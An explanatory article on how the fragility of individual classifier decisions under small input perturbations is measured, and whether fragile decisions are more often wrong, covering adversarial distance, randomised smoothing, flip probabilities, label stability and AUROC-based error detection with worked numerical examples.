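# Decisional fragility: whether small input changes that flip a classifier's decision show that the decision is unreliable

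## What is a fragile decision, and how is a reliability score judged?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as cat, dog and truck. Its decision about a picture is fragile if a change too small to alter what the picture shows makes the program pick another class. Researchers study fragility because they want to know which individual decisions to trust, and overall accuracy doesn't show that. Detavernier and De Bock (2025) point out in *Robustness quantification* that even when a medical classifier is right 99% of the time, a user still wants to know whether the current prediction is among the 1% that are wrong.

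Suppose a classifier labels two photographs "cat", each with a confidence of 0.84. After a very slight blur, it still labels the first "cat" but labels the second "dog". The confidence values gave no reason to treat the photographs differently, but the blur seems to. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, showed similar real pairs from STL-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. In one pair, the classifier had given both images the same confidence but had classified only one correctly. They blurred each image, mirrored it, turned it grey and altered its contrast and gamma (the curve that relates pixel values to brightness). The classifier's probabilities changed a lot for the misclassified image and stayed fairly steady for the correctly classified one. A second pair, with both confidences close to 1, behaved the same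 way. These examples were hand-picked, so they illustrate the idea but don't show how often it holds.

### What the classifier computes

The classifier produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the logits for the second photograph are 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, softmax gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here cat. That probability, 0.844, is the maximum softmax probability, which is what "confidence" usually means in this literature. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits, here 3 − 1 = 2.

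Confidence and margin are closely related, but predictions with the same confidence can have different margins. The margin depends only on the ratio between the top two probabilities, whereas confidence, the maximum softmax probability, also depends on the probabilities of the other classes. For example, a prediction with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and almost 0 has the same confidence as one with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Its margin is about 0.4, compared with 1.1 for the other, because its runner-up is much closer to the top class.

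The blur changes the logits to, say, 1.8 for cat, 2.1 for dog and 0.2 for truck, so the classifier now picks dog. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, call the change in the logits, here −1.2, +1.1 and +0.2, the logit displacement. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for first place, and the blur has moved this photograph across it.

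A perturbation is a small change to the input that should leave the true class unchanged, and a flip is a change in the predicted class caused by a perturbation. The condition on the true class matters because if a blur removed the only feature that distinguished a cat from a dog, the classifier would not be at fault for changing its prediction. Kalita and Singh checked their own perturbations by giving 360 perturbed and 60 untouched images, without their labels, to a second model that handles both images and text. It assigned all 420 to their original class. This result is reassuring, although no person checked the images.

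Decisional fragility is how easily or how often the predicted class for one input flips when the input is perturbed, and stability is its opposite. The simplest measure is label stability, the share of a fixed set of perturbations that leave the predicted class unchanged. Other measures are based on the smallest change that flips the class. The property has no settled name, and papers also use "perturbation consistency", "prediction robustness" and "invariance" to mean roughly the same thing.

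### Stable, correct, calibrated

A stable decision can still be wrong. Stability means that the classifier gives the same output on slightly different versions of one input, whether or not that output matches the true label. A classifier that has learned to label every animal on snow a wolf may keep labeling a husky a wolf however much the picture is blurred, and a correct decision about a borderline picture may flip after a very small change.

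A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of t, a fraction t of the predictions it makes with confidence t are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. Because calibration is a property of groups of predictions, it can't be assessed for a single photograph, which is part of why people look for something else to examine in individual cases.

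Two other ideas have similar names. One is instability under retraining, which Miller and Blume (2026) study in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*. Here a decision flips when somebody retrains the model, even though the patient's data stay the same. They trained each type of model 100 times, varying either the sample of training data or only the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training). They then computed an "empirical decision flip rate", the share of all pairs of retrained models that disagree about whether a patient falls above the treatment threshold. The rate is highest, at about 0.5, when the 100 models split evenly. For large neural networks, changing the seed alone moved individual risk estimates about as much as drawing a new training sample did. This instability is a real reason to doubt a decision,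 but it comes from arbitrariness in the model, whereas input fragility concerns how small input changes affect the decision of one finished model.

The "Fragility Index" is less closely related to decisional fragility. Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, use it to grade a whole classifier by the danger of its confident mistakes, without perturbing a particular image to see whether the decision flips. In their toy example with two positives and two negatives, classifiers A and B both assign the positives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. A assigns the negatives 0.2 and 0.7, and B assigns them 0.1 and 0.8. Both classifiers rank one negative above one positive and have the same accuracy, but B's mistake is more confident. The index penalises such large errors by measuring how fast the average ranking error could grow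 as the data drift away from the sample.

### Ranking predictions to find the wrong ones

Fragility is useful as a warning only if fragile decisions are wrong more often than stable ones. The standard test is misclassification detection, which gives each of a classifier's predictions on labelled test images a score and checks whether the wrong predictions score lower than the right ones. The score can be the prediction's confidence, its stability or any other measure.

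Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, judged scores by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), because counting how often a score is right can hide its failure to find errors. If the classifier is correct on 95% of images, a detector that accepts every prediction is right 95% of the time but finds no errors. The curve plots the share of correct predictions accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted as the cut-off moves. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score with no information gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Ties usually count as one half, a convention that *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) follows.

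With a handful of predictions one can do this by hand. The numbers below are invented. Six predictions, C and F wrong, each with a confidence and a count of how many of six perturbations left the class unchanged:

| Prediction | Correct? | Confidence | Perturbations survived (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.99 | 6 |
| B | yes | 0.97 | 5 |
| C | no | 0.95 | 3 |
| D | yes | 0.90 | 6 |
| E | yes | 0.70 | 4 |
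| F | no | 0.55 | 4 |

Pairing each of the four correct predictions with each of the two wrong ones, C and F, gives eight pairs. Ranking by confidence puts all four correct predictions above F, for four points, but only A and B above C, for two more. The AUROC is 6/8, or 0.75. Ranking by stability puts all four above C, for four points. It also puts A, B and D above F and ties E with F, for another three and a half. The AUROC is then 7.5/8, or about 0.94.

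Stability does better than confidence here because C, the confident mistake, is fragile in the table. If C's decision had stayed the same under all six perturbations, A and D would only tie with it, B and E would rank below it, and stability's result would drop to 4.5/8, about 0.56, well below that of confidence. Whether confident mistakes tend to be fragile is an empirical question, and much of the case for or against stability scores depends on the answer.

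Someone who must act on the predictions may prefer the accuracy-rejection curve, which assumes that the system can decline to answer and pass a case on. That option goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow in 1957. In *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010) plot accuracy on the cases the system answers against the share it rejects. The curve starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy and ends, by convention, at 100% when every case is rejected.

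In the example, the curve starts at 4/6, or 67%. Rejecting by lowest confidence removes F first, and accuracy rises to 80%. The next two rejections remove E and D, which are both correct, so accuracy falls to 75% and then 67%. The fourth removes C, leaving A and B and an accuracy of 100%. Rejecting by lowest stability removes C first, which also gives 80%. E and F then tie, so the second rejection gives either 100% or 75%, depending on which is removed, and the third gives 100% either way. A perfect ranking would reach 100% in two rejections. Such ties are to be expected, because a count out of six has only seven possible values, and in a large test set thousands of predictions will share the highest value.

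Accuracy-rejection curves can cross, so the better choice may depend on how many cases one can afford to reject. In one of the simulations that Nadeem and colleagues ran, a support vector machine began at about 87% accuracy and a random forest at 85%, but at a rejection rate of 50% the forest was ahead. A single number for the area under the curve hides this. (Many papers plot the same information upside down, as error rate against the share of cases kept, and then a smaller area is better.)

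Both measures can mislead when the classifiers differ. A more accurate classifier has less error to remove, so it gets a better area under the error curve regardless of how well it ranks its predictions. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) explains this problem and corrects for it by subtracting the area that a perfect ranking would have achieved. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) describe a different weakness of AUROC in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. A method that alters the classifier also alters which predictions are wrong, so it can raise its AUROC by adding mistakes that are easy to spot. The cleanest comparison holds the classifier fixed and changes only the score. Even then, the best score by one measure may not be the best by the other, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) note in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*

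### Ranking is not calibration

The mean confidence of the six predictions is 0.84 and their accuracy is 0.67, so the invented classifier is over-confident by about 0.18. Multiplying every confidence by 0.79 lowers the mean to 0.67 and removes the over-confidence on average. But C still has higher confidence than D and E, the AUROC is still 6/8, and the same cases are rejected at any given rejection rate. Rabanser and Papernot make the general point that a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the set of accepted predictions unchanged.

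Temperature scaling, the most common fix for over-confidence, divides all logits by one number, the temperature, before softmax. This never changes the predicted class. Rabanser and Papernot point out that with several classes it can change how images rank by maximum softmax probability, although Kalita and Singh write that it does not. For example, at a temperature of 2, the top value of a prediction of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 falls to 0.47, while the top value of a prediction of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 falls to 0.52, which reverses their order. In practice this matters little. Across the 16 combinations of dataset and convolutional network (the standard design for images) for which Kalita and Singh report the comparison, the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability was 0.876 both with and without temperature scaling.

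A classifier can be badly calibrated and still tend to be less confident when it is wrong. The classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026) had a mean confidence of 0.981 on a sample of 1,000 images, where its accuracy was 92.4%. Its confidence still separated right from wrong test predictions with an AUROC of 0.923. Overconfidence alone is therefore not a reason to replace confidence with stability for finding mistakes.

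### The score to beat

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline in 2016 and found the same mixture. The score was misleading as a probability, but it was usually lower for mistakes than for correct answers, which is enough for a ranking. On three image collections of rising difficulty, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes), it detected errors with AUROCs of 0.97, 0.93 and 0.87. Yet the wrong predictions had average confidences of 86%, 80% and 66%, and the digit classifier labelled random noise as a digit with 91% confidence.

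We should also expect a strong baseline on theoretical grounds. Detavernier and De Bock observe that if a model's probabilities matched the real ones, one minus the maximum probability would be exactly the chance of error, and no other score could improve on it. A stability score can therefore improve on this baseline only by making up for errors in the model's probabilities.

Ten years of attempts to improve on softmax confidence have had less success than one might expect. Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research traditions under many kinds of changed data, and the plain softmax score performed best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that none of the more advanced scores it tested beat softmax confidence consistently across datasets. Softmax confidence also requires no extra runs, since the classifier computes it in the same run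 as its decision. Label stability over six perturbations takes seven runs per image, so a stability score is worth the extra computation only if it finds errors that confidence misses.

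## How is the fragility of a single decision measured?

One can measure the fragility of a single decision by finding the smallest input change that flips it, estimating how often random noise would flip it, or counting how many of a short list of chosen changes flip it. These measures can disagree about which of two decisions is more fragile. They all change the input and keep the classifier fixed, whereas robustness quantification changes the model's probabilities.

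### The smallest change that flips the decision

The adversarial distance of an input x is the length of the shortest change δ that makes the classifier f choose another class:

r(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Length usually means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels or features. The name comes from research on attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an input to make the classifier fail. The same problem arises in research on explanations. A rejected loan applicant may want to know the smallest change to her file that would have got her the loan, and the altered file is called a "counterfactual". *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) uses the two terms interchangeably because the mathematics is the same.

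For a linear classifier the distance has an exact formula. Such a classifier computes the logit of class i as zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where wᵢ is a list of weights, one per feature, and bᵢ is a constant. If the predicted class is t, the gap zₜ − zᵢ shrinks fastest when the input moves directly against the weight difference wₜ − wᵢ. Each unit of movement in that direction removes ‖wₜ − wᵢ‖ from the gap, so the gap reaches zero at a distance of

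rᵢ = (zₜ − zᵢ) / ‖wₜ − wᵢ‖

and the adversarial distance is the smallest rᵢ among the rival classes. Take the photograph with logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, and suppose that a linear classifier with two features produced them. Let the weight difference be (3, 4) between cat and dog, which has length 5, and (8, −6) between cat and truck, which has length 10. The boundary with dog is then 2/5 = 0.4 away and the boundary with truck 3/10 = 0.3 away. Dog is the runner-up, but truck is the class that the smallest flipping change would produce.

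In a linear classifier with two classes, the denominator is the same for every input. Ranking decisions by distance then gives the same order as ranking them by logit margin or by confidence, so distance is no better than confidence for finding errors. In a neural network, the logits change more steeply around some inputs than around others, so two decisions with the same margin can lie at different distances from the boundary.

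Networks have no such formula, so people search for the smallest change that flips the decision. DeepFool, a widely used attack, treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation and repeats until the class changes. Even when the search succeeds, a shorter flipping change may exist, so an attack gives only an upper bound on the distance. If the search is poor, the bound is too high and the decision looks more stable than it is. Searching can also be difficult in practice. Scher and Trügler had to switch methods because the library that found counterfactuals for a small dataset of iris flowers had trouble converging on a radar dataset with 32 features.

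### Lower bounds on the distance

Ruling out every flip within some distance requires a limit on how fast the logits can change. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between the size of a change in its output and the size of the change in its input. If the gap zₜ − zᵢ has Lipschitz constant Lᵢ, moving the input by r shrinks the gap by at most Lᵢ × r, so the input must move by at least (zₜ − zᵢ)/Lᵢ before class i's logit can exceed class t's. For a linear classifier, Lᵢ equals ‖wₜ − wᵢ‖ and this bound is the exact distance to the boundary between the two classes.

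For a network, the usual shortcut is to work out the most that each layer can stretch its input and multiply these factors together. The product, K, limits how far the whole list of logits can move. An inequality that Kalita and Singh use turns this into a statement about flips: a flip requires the logit margin to be at most √2 times the length of the logit displacement. The √2 comes from the cheapest way to close a gap, which is to lower the top logit and raise the runner-up by the same amount, a. That closes 2a of the gap with a displacement of length √2 × a. So no input change shorter than the margin divided by √2 × K can flip the decision. (Kalita and Singh also derive a statistical, "conformal" certificate from the inequality.)

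K is usually far too large. If ten layers can each double the length of their input, K is 1,024, and a margin of 2 guarantees stability only up to a distance of about 0.0014. In practice, the layers rarely all stretch the same input direction by the maximum amount, so the true distance may be hundreds of times greater. If an attack finds a flip at 0.6, the true distance could be anywhere between 0.0014 and 0.6. Verification programs can do better by checking a whole box around the input, but Scher and Trügler note that these programs work only under strong restrictions on the perturbations.

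Randomised smoothing needs no access to the network's weights. One makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common class. This vote is itself a classifier, the smoothed classifier. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class. If the original image moves by r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The worst case is a flat boundary directly in the way, and there p falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The winning class keeps more than half of the vote as long as

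r < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, no change shorter than 0.58 can flip the vote.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the certified distance is calculated from a cautious estimate. If 100 noisy copies all receive the same class, one can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.933, which certifies a distance of 1.5σ. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the certified distance rises to about 3.8σ. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) reports that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter used 100,000 samples per input in their 2019 work on smoothing. The guarantee covers the class that wins the vote among the noisy copies, which may differ from the class the network assigns to the clean image.

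### How likely is a flip?

Ordinary noise has no reason to point in the worst direction. For someone worried about sensor errors and not attackers, the more relevant quantity is the flip probability,

P(x) = Pr[f(x + ε) ≠ f(x)]

where ε is a random error drawn from a stated distribution. Scher and Trügler let the distribution depend on the input, because a thermometer, for example, may be less accurate at high temperatures. (The general formula in their main text also divides by the size of the region in which the class differs. That can't be right for a probability, and their worked solutions leave it out.) They ignore whether the original prediction is correct. Their example is an insurer whose customer disputes a rejection and who would like to show that slightly different data would have led to the same decision.

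Scher and Trügler argue that the nearest boundary point is not enough to determine this probability, partly because noise can be much larger in some directions than in others. Suppose that two inputs both have an adversarial distance of 0.05. For one, the nearest boundary point lies along the axis of a sensor whose error has a standard deviation of 0.01. For the other, it lies along the axis of a sensor whose error has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are normal, the accurate sensor must be off by at least five standard deviations toward the boundary to flip the decision, which has a probability of about 0.00003%. The noisy sensor needs to be off by only half a standard deviation, which has a probability of about 31%, roughly a million times higher.

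Checking how probable the nearest flipping point is under the noise corrects the distance measure for the two sensors, but fails when the boundary bends. Scher and Trügler consider a rule that assigns class 1 only if two features both exceed their thresholds, so the boundary forms a right-angled corner. Suppose each feature has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. A point that is 1 above one threshold and far above the other flips with a probability of 16%. A point that is 1 above both flips with a probability of 29%, because noise can carry it across either edge, even though the nearest flipping point is just as far away and just as probable under the noise as in the first case.

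The same reasoning explains how an image can have a tiny adversarial distance and still keep its class under heavy random noise. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of them moves the image by a total of about 5.5. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and that part has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the boundary is flat and 0.3 away, the noise pushes the image across it about 0.13% of the time, while an attacker who knows the direction can cross it by moving the image slightly more than 0.3.

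A simple way to estimate the flip probability is to draw many errors from the distribution, add each to the input, run the classifier and calculate the share of runs in which the class changes (the Monte Carlo method). This works for any classifier, including one whose internals are secret. With N draws the standard error is √(P(1 − P)/N), so 10,000 draws estimate a flip probability of 31% to within about half a percentage point. Rare flips need far more draws. At a flip probability of 0.00003%, one would expect a single flip in about 3.5 million draws. If 10,000 draws produce no flip, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about 0.03%.

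Han and colleagues point out that the standard error of a sampling estimate doesn't depend on the number of features. They use the method on images, where about 10,000 samples per image were enough for the estimate to settle. Scher and Trügler therefore seem too pessimistic in thinking that sampling is bound to fail for inputs with many features because there is too much space to explore. For images, it is probably harder to say what the noise distribution should be, because a camera doesn't add independent errors to every pixel. If the estimate uses the wrong distribution, it will be wrong even if it is precise.

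Scher and Trügler also compared the two measures on real data, using a random forest trained on the iris data and a neural network trained on the radar data. For each test case, they computed the adversarial distance and the flip probability, the latter from 10,000 draws. The resulting rankings of the cases partly differed, and how closely they matched depended on the assumed size of the noise. Changing which errors tended to occur together also changed the estimates on the iris data, but made little difference on the radar data.

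Their most realistic test used a network that predicted whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria would fall below 10 km. Its inputs were ten weather variables from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that comes in ten slightly different versions. The spread among the versions gave a separate noise distribution for each hour. The flip probability was close to zero for many hours and never exceeded 50%. The adversarial distance could not have shown this because it does not account for uncertainty in the weather data.

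### Calculating the flip probability without sampling

Han and colleagues propose formulas that give nearly the same answer as ten thousand runs per decision, but much faster. They start from a linear classifier with two classes and independent noise of standard deviation σ in every feature. The probability that the class stays the same is Φ(r/σ), where r is the adversarial distance. In this case, ranking all decisions by fragility gives the same order whether one uses the distance or the flip probability.

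With more classes, adding the probabilities of crossing each boundary counts some flips twice, because the noise can cross more than one boundary. In the linear example above, the boundaries with dog and truck are 0.4 and 0.3 away. For σ = 0.2, the noise crosses them with probabilities of 2.3% and 6.7%, which add up to 9.0%. Since the two weight differences are at right angles, the crossings are independent, and the flip probability is 1 − 0.977 × 0.933, or 8.8%. If the boundaries were parallel and on the same side of the input, noise that crossed the farther one would always cross the nearer one too, and the flip probability would be 6.7%. Han and colleagues account for all the angles at once with the multivariate normal distribution, which makes the result exact for any linear classifier.

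They then treat the network as if it were linear. Their Taylor estimator replaces the weight differences with the gradients of the logit gaps at the input, which measure how steeply each gap changes as the pixels change. The estimator is accurate when the boundary is nearly flat across the range of the noise, and its error grows with the noise and the boundary's curvature. Their other estimator, MMSE (minimum mean squared error), averages the gaps and gradients over a few noisy copies of the input, so the approximation reflects the neighbourhood of the input as well as the input itself. Five copies were enough for the MMSE estimate to stabilise.

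Han and colleagues checked the Taylor and MMSE estimators against sampling with 10,000 draws on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18, a common image network. MMSE was more accurate, and both estimators were more accurate when the noise was small. For 50 images, sampling took almost 20 minutes on a graphics processor, while the Taylor estimator took 2 seconds and MMSE took 6. The paper's text gives speed-ups of 35 and 17 times, far less than these timings imply. Unlike sampling, both estimators need access to the network's gradients.

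The softmax confidence was the least accurate estimate of the flip probability in this comparison because it ignores the noise level and the steepness of each gap. Softmax gives the predicted class a probability of 1/(1 + Σ exp(−gap)), with one term for each rival class. Han and colleagues use an approximation of the same form for the probability of keeping the class, but it first divides each gap by the noise level and by the steepness of that gap. Softmax therefore gives the same value to two decisions with equal gaps, even if one lies in a much steeper region and is easier to flip. The comparison does not show whether decisions in steeper regions are also wrong more often.

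### Agreement across a fixed set of transformations

Most studies that use stability to look for errors in images take a cheaper route. They choose a few transformations, such as a slight blur, a shift or a change of brightness, and apply the same ones to every image. If the transformations are T₁ to T_K, label stability is

S(x) = (1/K) × (number of k for which f(Tₖ(x)) = f(x))

The calculation needs only the predicted classes, so it works even when a classifier doesn't report probabilities.

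Where the probabilities are available, one can measure how much they move, whether or not the class flips. A standard choice is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(x) = (1/K) × Σₖ KL(p(x) ‖ p(Tₖ(x))), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) ln(p(c)/q(c)), summed over the classes c.

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. The blur that flipped the photograph from cat to dog changed its probabilities from 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 to 0.392, 0.529 and 0.079, a divergence of 0.45. Suppose another transformation gives 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The class is still cat, so the image counts as unchanged under label stability, but the divergence of 0.15 reflects the shift in probability towards dog.

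The divergence can rise even when a transformation makes the classifier more confident in "cat". If the new probabilities are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, for example, it rises to 0.08. And if the classifier gives almost no probability to its original class after a transformation, the divergence can be so large that this one transformation dominates the average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids such large values by comparing each set of probabilities with the average of the two sets. It can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, and for the blur it is 0.12.

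Label stability is a coarse score when it is computed from only a few transformations. Suppose six transformations are drawn at random and none flips the class. A decision with a true flip rate of 39% would give this result about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05), so six draws without a flip rule out only flip rates above 39%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 draws without a flip, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. If one of the six draws flips the class, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.4% to 64%.

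This calculation doesn't strictly apply to a fixed list of transformations, because the list isn't a random sample. A score from six chosen transformations is exact for those six but doesn't measure the effect of any others. The choice of list therefore matters a great deal. For example, a network trained on mirrored copies of every image has learned to ignore mirroring, so an unchanged decision on a mirrored test image is weak evidence of stability.

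Testing a decision with six transformations can take more computation than the six extra runs they require. Kalita and Singh put the extra computation for their six mild perturbations at 8 to 15 times that of a single run.

### Measurement error and missing fields in tables

Tabular data suit this kind of test better than images, because the possible error in each value is often known. In *A Reference Process for Judging Reliability of Classification Results in Predictive Analytics* (2021), Staudinger, Schuetz and Schrefl proposed recording the precision of each feature while building a model and using it later to test individual predictions. A developer writes a "perturbation option" for each feature, such as "vary the temperature within the accuracy of the sensor", and gives it a colour. Red means the prediction should never change, since the true value could lie anywhere in the tested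 range. Orange means a change calls for a closer look, and green means a change is expected.

Their example is a bank's model that predicts whether a customer will take out a long-term deposit. For a single man of 20, the model predicted no. They varied his balance in steps of 1% up to 10% either way, tried all three marital statuses and switched the entry for credit in default. These options make 125 altered customers, and the model gave 41 of them the opposite prediction. Changing only the default entry from no to yes flipped the prediction, but small changes to the balance alone did not. A customer in default may really behave differently, so this flip doesn't show that the model is unreliable. The option was only orange because the change isn't a perturbation in the strict sense.

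*Implementing the Perturbation Approach for Reliability Assessment* (Staudinger, Großauer and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to three models that predicted whether flights at Atlanta airport would be too early, on time or too late. The team defined 14 perturbation options, mostly from the published accuracy of weather sensors: 5 degrees for wind direction, 0.25 miles for visibility, and 2 knots or 5% for wind speed. They also varied the aircraft's dimensions slightly, because the flight records gave only the general type and a Boeing 737's wingspan can range from 93 to 112.6 feet. They changed one feature at a time and flagged a prediction if any change flipped it.

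| Model | Share of 65,801 predictions flagged | Accuracy when flagged | Accuracy when not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 11.0% | 49.9% | 76.3% |
| Gradient boosting | 20.2% | 56.0% | 80.1% |
| Adaptive boosting | 17.6% | 53.2% | 75.4% |

The flagged predictions were clearly less accurate. An expert who corrected every flagged random forest prediction would fix 88% more errors than one who corrected the same number chosen at random. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, and Staudinger and colleagues did not compare their flags with the models' own confidence. Only about a fifth of the random forest's errors were among the flagged predictions. Testing features one at a time also misses flips that occur only when two small errors are combined. Each additional option gives a prediction another chance to be flagged, so the share of flagged cases depends partly on how many options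 someone wrote.

Sometimes a whole field is missing or out of date. Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates*, measure how a prediction holds up as the fields behind it disappear. They group all the columns that come from the same original variable and "remove" a group by replacing its values with a neutral baseline, by default the average in the training data. The procedure for one prediction has four steps:

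1. Remove each group on its own and record how much the logit margin falls. (For models that output only probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities take the place of logits.)
2. Sort the groups by this fall and remove them cumulatively, starting with the most important, up to a fixed depth, by default ten.
3. Record the flip budget, which is the number of removals at the first flip, and the average share of the margin lost along the way.
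4. Weaken groups gradually instead of removing them, and record the lowest severity at which the class flips.

The final score, called the fragility dominance score, averages three terms: the average lost share of the margin, one divided by the flip budget, and one divided by the flip severity. The formula 1 − exp(−u) then converts this average, u, to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a margin of 2 falls to 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6 over three removals. The losses, counting zero at the start, are 0, 40%, 80% and 130%, which average 0.625. The class flips at the third removal, so the flip budget is 3. If gradual weakening flips the class at a severity of 0.5, the three terms are 0.625, 0.33 and 2, and the score is 0.63. The terms have equal weights, but the severity term contributes most here, and a flip at a severity of 0.1 would raise it to 10. A prediction that flips under mild weakening will therefore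 score near 1 whatever the other terms are.

The certificate is a record that another auditor can reproduce exactly from the same model, groups, baseline and settings. Despite its name, it is not a guarantee like those from Lipschitz bounds or smoothing. The flip budget is also not always the smallest number of groups whose removal could flip the class. Cenacchi and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search on 2,048 cases and report an exact match in 86.9% and an overestimate in 9.2%. These should add up to 100%, because removing groups in a fixed order can't flip the class with fewer groups than the true minimum. The paper doesn't explain the missing 3.9%.

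The main experiment tested several kinds of model on seven public datasets, on subjects such as income, credit and electricity prices. Cenacchi and colleagues called a prediction brittle if its confidence was at least 0.90 and it either flipped or lost half its margin under a separate set of stresses: random masking of groups, random dropout within groups, and small amounts of noise. The fragility score separated brittle predictions from the rest with an AUROC of 0.915. The best score based on the model's output alone reached 0.510, and maximum softmax probability reached 0.434. In a more natural test, which removed only fields that go missing in the source data, the fragility score's AUROC fell to 0.827. The best alternative, a score based on each group's contribution to the prediction, reached 0.696.

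The AUROC here measures how well one kind of stress test predicts the outcome of another, and replacing fields with a baseline has much in common with masking them. It doesn't measure whether the predictions were wrong. The definition of brittleness also puts confidence at a disadvantage, because a low-confidence prediction can never count as brittle. Reviewing the top 20% of cases finds 88.9% of the brittle ones according to the text, but 91.4% according to the accompanying table. The result does support the narrower claim that a prediction can be very confident and still depend on one or two fields.

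### What each measure needs and costs

The compute figures below are for one decision, and a "run" is one pass of an input through the classifier. Attacks have no single figure because the compute they need varies too much between methods.

| Measure | What it needs | What it gives | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance | A linear classifier and its weights | The smallest flipping change | 1 run and one division per rival class | Does not apply to networks |
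| Attack | Gradients or many queries | An upper bound on the distance | Several runs to many thousands | A poor search makes a decision look stable |
| Lipschitz bound | The weights of every layer | A lower bound on the distance | 1 run, after a single calculation for the network | Often far too small to be useful |
| Randomised smoothing | Predicted classes only | A lower bound for the smoothed classifier | Up to 100,000 runs | Says nothing certain about the original classifier |
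| Sampled flip probability | Predicted classes and a noise distribution | The chance of a flip | About 10,000 runs | Misses rare flips and depends on the assumed noise |
| Taylor and MMSE estimators | Gradients and a noise distribution | An approximate chance of a flip | 1 run (Taylor) or 5 runs (MMSE), plus gradients | Inaccurate for strong noise or curved boundaries |
| Label stability | Predicted classes and a list of transformations | The share of transformations without a flip | 7 runs for six transformations | Coarse, and depends on the list |
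| Output divergence | Probabilities and a list of transformations | The average change in the probabilities | 7 runs for six transformations | Also counts changes that make the decision firmer |
| Changes within measurement error | Predicted classes and the accuracy of each feature | A flag if any change flips the class | 1 run, plus 1 per altered value | Misses combined errors if features change singly |
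| Counterfactual Fragility Certificate | Probabilities, feature groups and a baseline | A removal record and a fragility score | 40 runs for 14 groups, ten removals and 15 weakening tests | Depends on the grouping and the baseline |

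## Are fragile decisions wrong more often?

Fragile decisions should be wrong more often, because an input close to a well-placed boundary could almost as easily belong to the class on the other side. A simple example has one feature and two equally common classes, A and B. The feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, and its mean is −1 in A and +1 in B. The best possible classifier puts its boundary at 0 and picks B above it. It is still wrong 16% of the time, because the two distributions overlap.

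When the feature has value x, class B is e^(2x) times as likely as class A. A decision at distance d from the boundary is therefore wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^(2d)). Adding normal noise with standard deviation 0.5 to the feature flips the decision with probability Φ(−d/0.5), with Φ as defined earlier.

| Distance from the boundary | Probability of error | Confidence | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
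| 0.1 | 45% | 55% | 42% |
| 1 | 12% | 88% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.003% |

Distance, flip probability and confidence rank the inputs in the same order here, so all three find errors equally well. But the flip probability does not estimate the probability of error. At a distance of 2, an error is more than 500 times as likely as a flip. Raising the standard deviation of the noise to 2 would make the same decision flip 16% of the time but leave its probability of error at 1.8%.

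### How a trained network differs from the example

A trained network may put its boundary in the wrong place. Suppose the classifier in the example puts it at 1.5 instead of 0. It assigns an input at 0.5 to A and an input at 2.5 to B. Both inputs are 1 away from the boundary, so the noise has a 2.3% chance of flipping either decision. But the first decision has a 73% chance of being wrong, and the second only 0.7%. The model's confidence is misleading in the same way if its probabilities have shifted along with its boundary.

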